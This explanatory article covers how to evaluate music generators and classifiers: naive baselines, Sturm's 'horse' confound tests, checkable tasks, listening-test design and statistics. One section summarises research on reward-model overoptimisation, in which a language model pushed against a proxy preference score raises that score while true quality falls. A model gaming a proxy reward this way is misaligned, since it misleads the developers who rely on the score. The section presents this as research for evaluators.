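| 4. Test for copying, with unseen real pieces as the baseline | Widespread copying | A search through the whole corpus | Transposed copies can escape, and averages hide rare ones |
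| 5. Change the key, the metre or the rules | Dependence on that feature of the corpus | New test material for each change | The training data may already include the change |
| 6. Set tasks with verifiable answers | Inability to do those tasks | Writing the tasks and a program to check them | Dull music can obey every rule |
| 7. Ask listeners to compare pieces blind | Pieces that people like less than the alternative | Weeks of work, and payment for listeners | Short clips hide faults of form, and a copied piece can win |

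### Testing the score first

A naive baseline shows how well a system can do without the skill in question. In *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments*, Sturm and Flexer (2023) trained seven simple classifiers to label ballroom dance recordings with one of eight styles. The classifiers were right 66 to 72% of the time, compared with 12 or 13% for random labels and 16% for always naming the most common style. The classifiers had learned something from the recordings, but the comparison does not show what they learned.

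Sturm and Flexer also tested whether the differences between the classifiers were real. On most measures, one family of classifiers looked slightly better than the other. But when they randomly divided the recordings into training and test sets 1,000 times, the best classifier from that family beat the best from the other only about three times in five. Repeating the split is easy, and it shows whether a lead could be due to chance in how the data was divided.

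The most useful naive generator is one that exactly matches the statistics being tested. *Learning to Generate Music with BachProp* (2018) compares several chorale generators by local statistics, such as note lengths, and points out that a simple n-gram model would match these perfectly. An n-gram model chooses each note from the few notes before it and does not model the piece's overall structure. The paper therefore also compares the lengths of whole pieces and how much they repeat from the corpus. Franca and Tong's samplers of common words served the same purpose in tests of generative perplexity.

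If nonsense passes, the researcher needs a different score or a more modest claim. If it fails, the researcher can next check whether the score falls steadily as real pieces are made worse, as Huang and colleagues did with noise and wrong notes. A harmless change, such as moving a whole piece up a tone, is a useful comparison. A score that falls for both wrong notes and a change of key penalizes anything unfamiliar, including a good piece in a rare key.

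### Clever Hans and the "horse" test

Clever Hans was a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. He failed when blindfolded or when nobody present knew the answer, because he was responding to small, unconscious movements of the person asking. Sturm (2014), in *On horses in MIR*, calls a music system a "horse" if it appears capable of a remarkable human feat but works "by using irrelevant characteristics (confounds)". A confound is a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the data.

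The test changes such a feature without changing the right answer. In *The "Horse" Inside*, Sturm (2016) applied it to a neural network that recognised seven ballroom dance styles. The network used the same algorithms as the winner of a 2013 competition and correctly classified 190 of 206 test recordings.

1. Choose a change that should not affect the answer. Sturm used two: altering the tempo without altering the pitch, and altering the pitch without altering the tempo.
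2. Take each recording that the network classified correctly and change it in steps of 1% until the network gets it wrong.
3. Take each recording that it classified wrongly and change it in the same way until the network gets it right.
4. Note how large the changes had to be.

Shifting the pitch by up to 16% made little difference, but tempo changes of at most 6% could raise the network's accuracy to perfect or lower it to the level of guessing. A 5% change lengthens or shortens a 30-second clip by only a second and a half. The network labelled most of the cha-chas as tangos after their tempo was increased by an average of 3.7 beats per minute.

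These results come from a search for the most damaging change to each recording, so they exaggerate how fragile the network would be in ordinary use. Sturm also stretched every recording by 32 different amounts, up to 15% in either direction. The network still recognised 66% of the waltzes but misclassified most of the altered recordings of every other style. This fairer measure still counts against the claim that the network recognised rhythms.

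A classifier that used only tempo did well on this collection, so high accuracy could not show whether a system had learned anything about rhythm. One could object that tempo is part of a dance, since competition rules set 120 to 128 beats per minute for the cha-cha and 124 to 132 for the tango. Sturm replies that these rules serve to balance skill and difficulty in competitions, and that several recordings in the collection break them.

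Sturm then narrowed down what the network was using by giving it recordings of a noise burst repeated at rates from 50 to 260 times a minute. The network assigned dance styles to many of them with high confidence, according to their speed. Accenting every third burst, as in a waltz, did not make it more likely to choose "waltz".

He then used the network to judge 6,020 random drum patterns that he had generated with the instruments and tempo of a jive. It classified 447 of them with maximum confidence, including 128 as jives, 122 as waltzes and 79 as tangos. Sturm found it hard to hear any resemblance to the dances in the patterns he examined. *How music listening programs can be easily fooled* describes an earlier version of this experiment with a system that recognised ten genres with 82% accuracy. That system picked out random compositions as perfect examples of each genre, but listeners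 could not recognise any of the genres in them.

Tempo and style were closely linked in the network's training data, which explains much of its behaviour. But in *¿el caballo viejo?*, Sturm repeated the tempo test with a collection of Latin music 4.5 times larger, where tempo seemed less closely tied to the labels, and tempo changes of at most 6% again had a large effect. Sturm and Flexer cite another system, a genre classifier that relied on sounds too low for people to hear, which had apparently entered the data when the recordings were collected.

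Different systems need to be tested with different changes. Pitch made no difference to Sturm's network, but Qin and Lerch (2019), in *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification*, used pitch shifts to show that a genre classifier can depend on the musicians' exact tuning frequency. A system that passes one such test may therefore fail another, and no list of tests can be complete.

A "horse" can still be useful. Someone who wants to sort dance music by tempo could use Sturm's network, whatever its labels are called. But the test shows that we can't infer a musical skill from a high score.

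### From classifiers to generators

The "horse" test depends on knowing the right answer. A waltz played 5% faster is still a waltz, so a different label is a mistake. A generator given the same opening in two keys may continue it in two different ways, and both may be good, so the researcher has to compare sets of outputs.

To test whether a chorale generator depends on key, for example, a researcher could take 100 openings by Bach and transpose each into a key that is rare in the corpus. The generator continues both versions, and the researcher transposes the continuations in the rare keys back to the original ones. If part-writing errors or blind ratings differ clearly between the two sets, the generator has tied to particular notes something it should have learned about the relationships between notes. Before the second transposition, the two sets would have different pitch histograms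 even if the generator were perfectly competent, so judging it by distance from the corpus would lead to the wrong conclusion.

The opposite test keeps the surface the same and changes what a good answer requires. Two melodies can contain the same notes in a different order, so that one ends firmly in the home key and the other moves away from it. A competent harmoniser should harmonise the two endings differently, but a generator that has only learned which chords are common might not.

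An instruction can also take a model outside its corpus, for example by asking for five beats in a bar, or for a bass line that never repeats a note. The results need careful interpretation:

- Many developers transpose their training pieces into all 12 keys. A generator trained in this way should pass a test of key, but this says nothing about how it would handle an unfamiliar metre.
- The encoding may have no symbol for the requested metre. A failure then reflects the encoding, not what the model learned about music.
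- A model that fails to write a chorale in 5/4 may still be excellent at Bach's style. The test matters only if the developer claims a more general ability.

Sturm and Ben-Tal, in *Taking the Models back to Music Practice*, applied this thinking to folk-rnn, a network that writes traditional dance tunes as text. They evaluated it by comparing statistics, assessing individual tunes as a composition teacher would, giving the model openings further and further from its training data, using it to help compose new tunes, and taking it to experienced musicians.

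They call the statistics a "first-order sanity check". *Music transcription modelling and composition using deep learning* (2016), the earlier paper on the same project, calls their relevance to the experience of music "highly questionable". Even so, the statistics revealed a lack of variety that no single tune could show. The 23,635 training tunes had 3,322 different layouts of bars and repeats, but 30,000 generated tunes had only 1,867. The 15 most common layouts covered 43% of the training tunes and 68% of the generated ones.

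The teacher's assessment revealed other faults. Sturm and Ben-Tal picked five tunes at random, without removing bad ones. They praised the opening of one for stating an idea, moving it to another pitch level and then breaking the pattern. Its second half had "little more than scale-wise motion" and no clear link to the first, and an unexpected C sharp served no purpose. Another tune held together better but wandered because it had no memorable idea. Note frequencies across the whole collection would show none of this. Five tunes are too few to estimate how common each fault is, but a developer can use them to decide what to look for in a larger sample.

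### Tasks with verifiable answers

A program can check the answers to some musical tasks. In transcription, for example, the correct notes are known if the recording is of a computer-controlled piano. *Sound and Music Biases in Deep Music Transcription Models* (2025) tested systems that turn piano recordings into notes, keeping the task the same but changing the music. Performance fell by about 14% on pieces from other genres and by about 52% on random notes.

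The researchers also re-recorded some of the original test pieces on their own piano, to separate the effect of a new sound from that of new music. The larger drop suggests that the systems relied partly on which notes usually occur together, though some of it may have come from random notes forming dense clusters that anyone would find hard to hear. That reliance may even help someone who transcribes only the usual kind of piano music.

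Generators can also be given tasks that a program can check. For example, a program can verify that a chorale keeps a given soprano melody, stays within the range of each voice, avoids parallel fifths and ends on the right chord. Sturm and Ben-Tal used a simpler check on 30,000 generated folk tunes. They counted mistakes in the notation, such as a first ending followed by another first ending, and found 110. The model had clearly learned to write valid notation, which is necessary for a good tune but far from sufficient.

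A model can pass such tasks most easily by doing very little. For example, four voices that hold one chord throughout never produce parallel fifths. Asking the model to harmonise a given melody rules this out, because the melody's notes will not all fit one chord. Each added task closes one loophole, but rules cannot require a piece to be interesting.

The number of attempts also matters. If 20% of a generator's chorales follow a rule by luck, the chance that at least one of ten follows it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A developer who reports the best of ten attempts should therefore also report the best of ten for every competing model, including the naive ones.

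Sturm and Flexer mention Sturm and Collins's proposal that researchers solve artificial but well-defined versions of hard musical problems. The results are easy to interpret, but they apply to the simplified problem and don't show whether people want to hear the music.

### Running a listening test

Sturm (2016) says in *Revisiting Priorities* that an evaluation should be relevant, meaning it logically addresses the question, and reliable, meaning it leads to a repeatable and statistically sound conclusion. A listening test can fail to meet either requirement.

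A listening test's relevance to quality depends first on what listeners have to decide. Many studies use what they call a musical Turing test, in which listeners decide which of two pieces a computer wrote. Kalonaris and Aljanaki (2020) report the criticism that such tests measure only whether people can tell two sources apart and reveal little about the quality of the music. Listeners can recognize a computer's piece because it is too regular and still find it pleasant, or they can mistake one for a human's because it is full of human-sounding mistakes. "Which do you prefer?" is a better question for overall quality, and "Which has the better harmony?" for one aspect of it.

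**Blinding.** Listeners should not know which generator wrote a piece, or that the researchers built one of the generators. The order within each pair should be random, in case people favour the first piece or the second. All pieces need the same instrument sounds and loudness, because inexperienced listeners can confuse the quality of a composition with the quality of the recording, as Lerch and colleagues warn. A program should choose the pieces at random, under a rule fixed before anyone hears them. If the researchers pick the pieces by hand, their taste also affects the results.

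**Listeners.** Lerch and colleagues note that musical expertise affects aesthetic judgments. People who know how to write chorales can judge the part-writing, while a general audience is better suited to judging background music for a game. A study that includes both groups should report their ratings separately, since an average can hide opposite preferences. The clips also have to be long enough for listeners to judge what the study is testing.

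Two generators can be equally bad, so some of the pairs that listeners compare should include music by people. For chorales, this could be work by Bach that is not in the training data and that few listeners will recognise. Shuffled pieces can be added as a low baseline. If listeners do not clearly prefer Bach to shuffled notes, the test is faulty. Another kind of music can also serve as a control. *Between the AI and Me*, by Sarmento, Loth and Barthet, compared listeners' views of progressive metal by people and by a generator, with rock music as the control group.

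**Agreement.** Two people who guess will agree on about half of the pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If two listeners agree on 70% of the pairs, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A low value may mean that the listeners were careless or that their tastes differ. Playing each listener some of the pairs again in the opposite order can distinguish the two, because only careless listeners will contradict themselves.

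### How many comparisons?

Suppose a developer wants to know whether people prefer a new chorale generator to an old one. Listeners choose between two chorales and cannot call a tie. If they have no real preference, the new generator will win about 50% of the comparisons. The developer decides that a true rate of 60% would be worth knowing about, accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the preference if it exists. The number of comparisons needed is

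n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, split between the two directions, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance. The numerator is 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39. Dividing it by 0.1 and squaring the result gives about 194 comparisons.

Smaller differences take far more comparisons to detect. A true win rate of 55% takes about 780 comparisons, while 70% takes only 47. Fang and colleagues' experts made 15 comparisons. With that many, the new generator would need 12 wins for a significant result, and it would get them only 9% of the time if its true win rate were 60%.

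The formula assumes that answers are independent, but answers from one person tend to be alike. If each listener judges ten pairs and any two of that person's answers have a correlation of 0.05, the total has to grow by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, from 194 answers to 282, which takes 29 listeners. The pieces need to vary for the same reason. If 194 people all hear the same two chorales, the result describes those two chorales and is weak evidence about the generators.

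If the generator wins half of 194 comparisons with Bach, the 95% confidence interval runs from 43% to 57%, so listeners might still prefer Bach by 57 to 43. Researchers who want to claim that a generator equals the human baseline should decide in advance the largest gap they would ignore, and collect enough answers to rule out a larger one.

Large tests have the opposite problem, because they can detect differences that nobody would care about. Sturm and Flexer cite a study by Urbano and colleagues in which statistically significant differences between music-similarity algorithms could be too small to matter to users. Reporting the share of comparisons won, as well as the significance, lets readers judge the size of the difference.

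### Preference scores are proxies too

In language modelling, the counterpart of scores such as TuneJury is the reward model, a network that predicts human preferences and whose predictions are used to train the language model further. Human preferences are closer to quality than resemblance to training data is, but they are still a proxy.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when developers optimise too hard against such a proxy. Paying people to judge every output would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

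One of their two methods, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. For this method, the change in the gold score fitted the formula

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the optimised model to the original one, and α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing from 32 candidates, as in the TuneJury experiment, gives 2.50 nats, so d is 1.58.

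If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score has risen by 1.58 × (1 − 0.2 × 1.58), or 1.08. It peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5 with a gain of 1.25, which would take about 1,400 candidates. Beyond that point the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising, and at d = 5 the gain is back to zero. Best-of-n would need an impractical number of candidates to get that far, but training can move a model much further from its starting point. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve, with log d replacing d inside the brackets. Larger proxies and more preference data reduced the decline.

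The study showed how the problem develops in models from 2022. Its gold standard was itself a network, so the study cannot show when human listeners would stop preferring the more optimised outputs. A developer can find out by collecting new human comparisons at several stages of optimisation. If the proxy's score rises between stages but the listeners' preference does not, the proxy has stopped being useful.

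Reward models and automatic metrics have much in common, but fewer than 10% of the citations Gehrmann analysed from 2021 to 2025 crossed between the two fields. He then tested each kind of score on the other's usual tasks.

The first test measured how often a translation metric from 2022 picked the translation that people had rated higher, in pairs where the ratings were close. From English into Chinese, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, a far larger language model. From Chinese into English, it was right only 59% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o. The metric was therefore a strong baseline in one direction, but nobody had included it when the benchmark came out.

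The second test asked whether the claims in a summary came from the original article. The best general language model's scores correlated at 0.50 with human judgments, compared with 0.59 for a model trained on judgments of this kind. Two of the language models agreed on 89% of the summaries, while human raters agreed on 73%. Gehrmann takes this as a sign that the two models responded to similar features. Agreement between automatic judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right, and adding a second judge may not reveal the first one's mistakes.

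Music developers should treat a preference score like any other metric and put it through the tests with naive generators and graded damage before anyone optimises for it. The score used for training should also differ from the one used for the final evaluation, preferably in both its network and its human data.

### Four imaginary generators

The table below applies the scores and checks to four hypothetical generators of Bach-style chorales. Nobody has built or tested these generators, so the results in the table are inferred.

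- The **shuffler** takes a training chorale and puts the notes of each voice in random order.
- The **copier** returns training chorales unchanged.
- The **imitator** writes new chorales with exactly the same distribution as the corpus, including its weak moments.
- The **improver** writes new chorales in a related style that expert listeners prefer to those in the corpus.

A generator passes a check if its pieces score at least as well as real chorales it has not seen. Held-out loss scores the model instead of its pieces, so a generator passes that check if its loss is close to the lowest possible.

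| Score or check | Shuffler | Copier | Imitator | Improver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scores* | | | | |
| Pitch and note-length histograms | Pass | Pass | Pass | May fail |
| Held-out loss | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail, perhaps narrowly |
| Generative perplexity, with a scorer trained on chorales | Fail | Pass | Pass | Uncertain |
| Fréchet distance from the corpus | Depends on the embedding | Pass | Pass | May fail |
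| Learned preference score | Probably fail | Pass | Pass | Pass, if the score works on unfamiliar styles |
| *Checks* | | | | |
| Distance with a held-out network | Depends on the embedding | Pass | Pass | May fail |
| Copying test | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Harmonising a new melody by the rules | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Writing in an unusual metre | Fail | Fail | Uncertain | Uncertain |
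| Blind comparison with unseen Bach | Fail | Tie | Tie | Win |

The copier ties with Bach in the blind comparison because its pieces are by Bach, so without a copying test, a listening test could make it look like a great success. The imitator passes every measure of resemblance, while the improver may fail several of them because of the qualities that listeners like. A learned preference score might rank the improver first, but only the blind comparison can confirm that ranking.

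It is unclear how well either of the better generators would write in the unusual metre, because Bach's chorales contain no examples of it. The imitator may have learned principles that carry over to five beats in a bar, or only habits that fit three and four. The improver writes better chorales in the usual metres, but that doesn't show that it can write well in five.

A real generator is likely to mix these types. If one in 20 of its chorales is a copy and the rest are imitations, a listening test of 100 pieces will include about five copies, which will hardly change the result. To find them, someone has to search the training data for the closest match to each piece and compare the two by ear.
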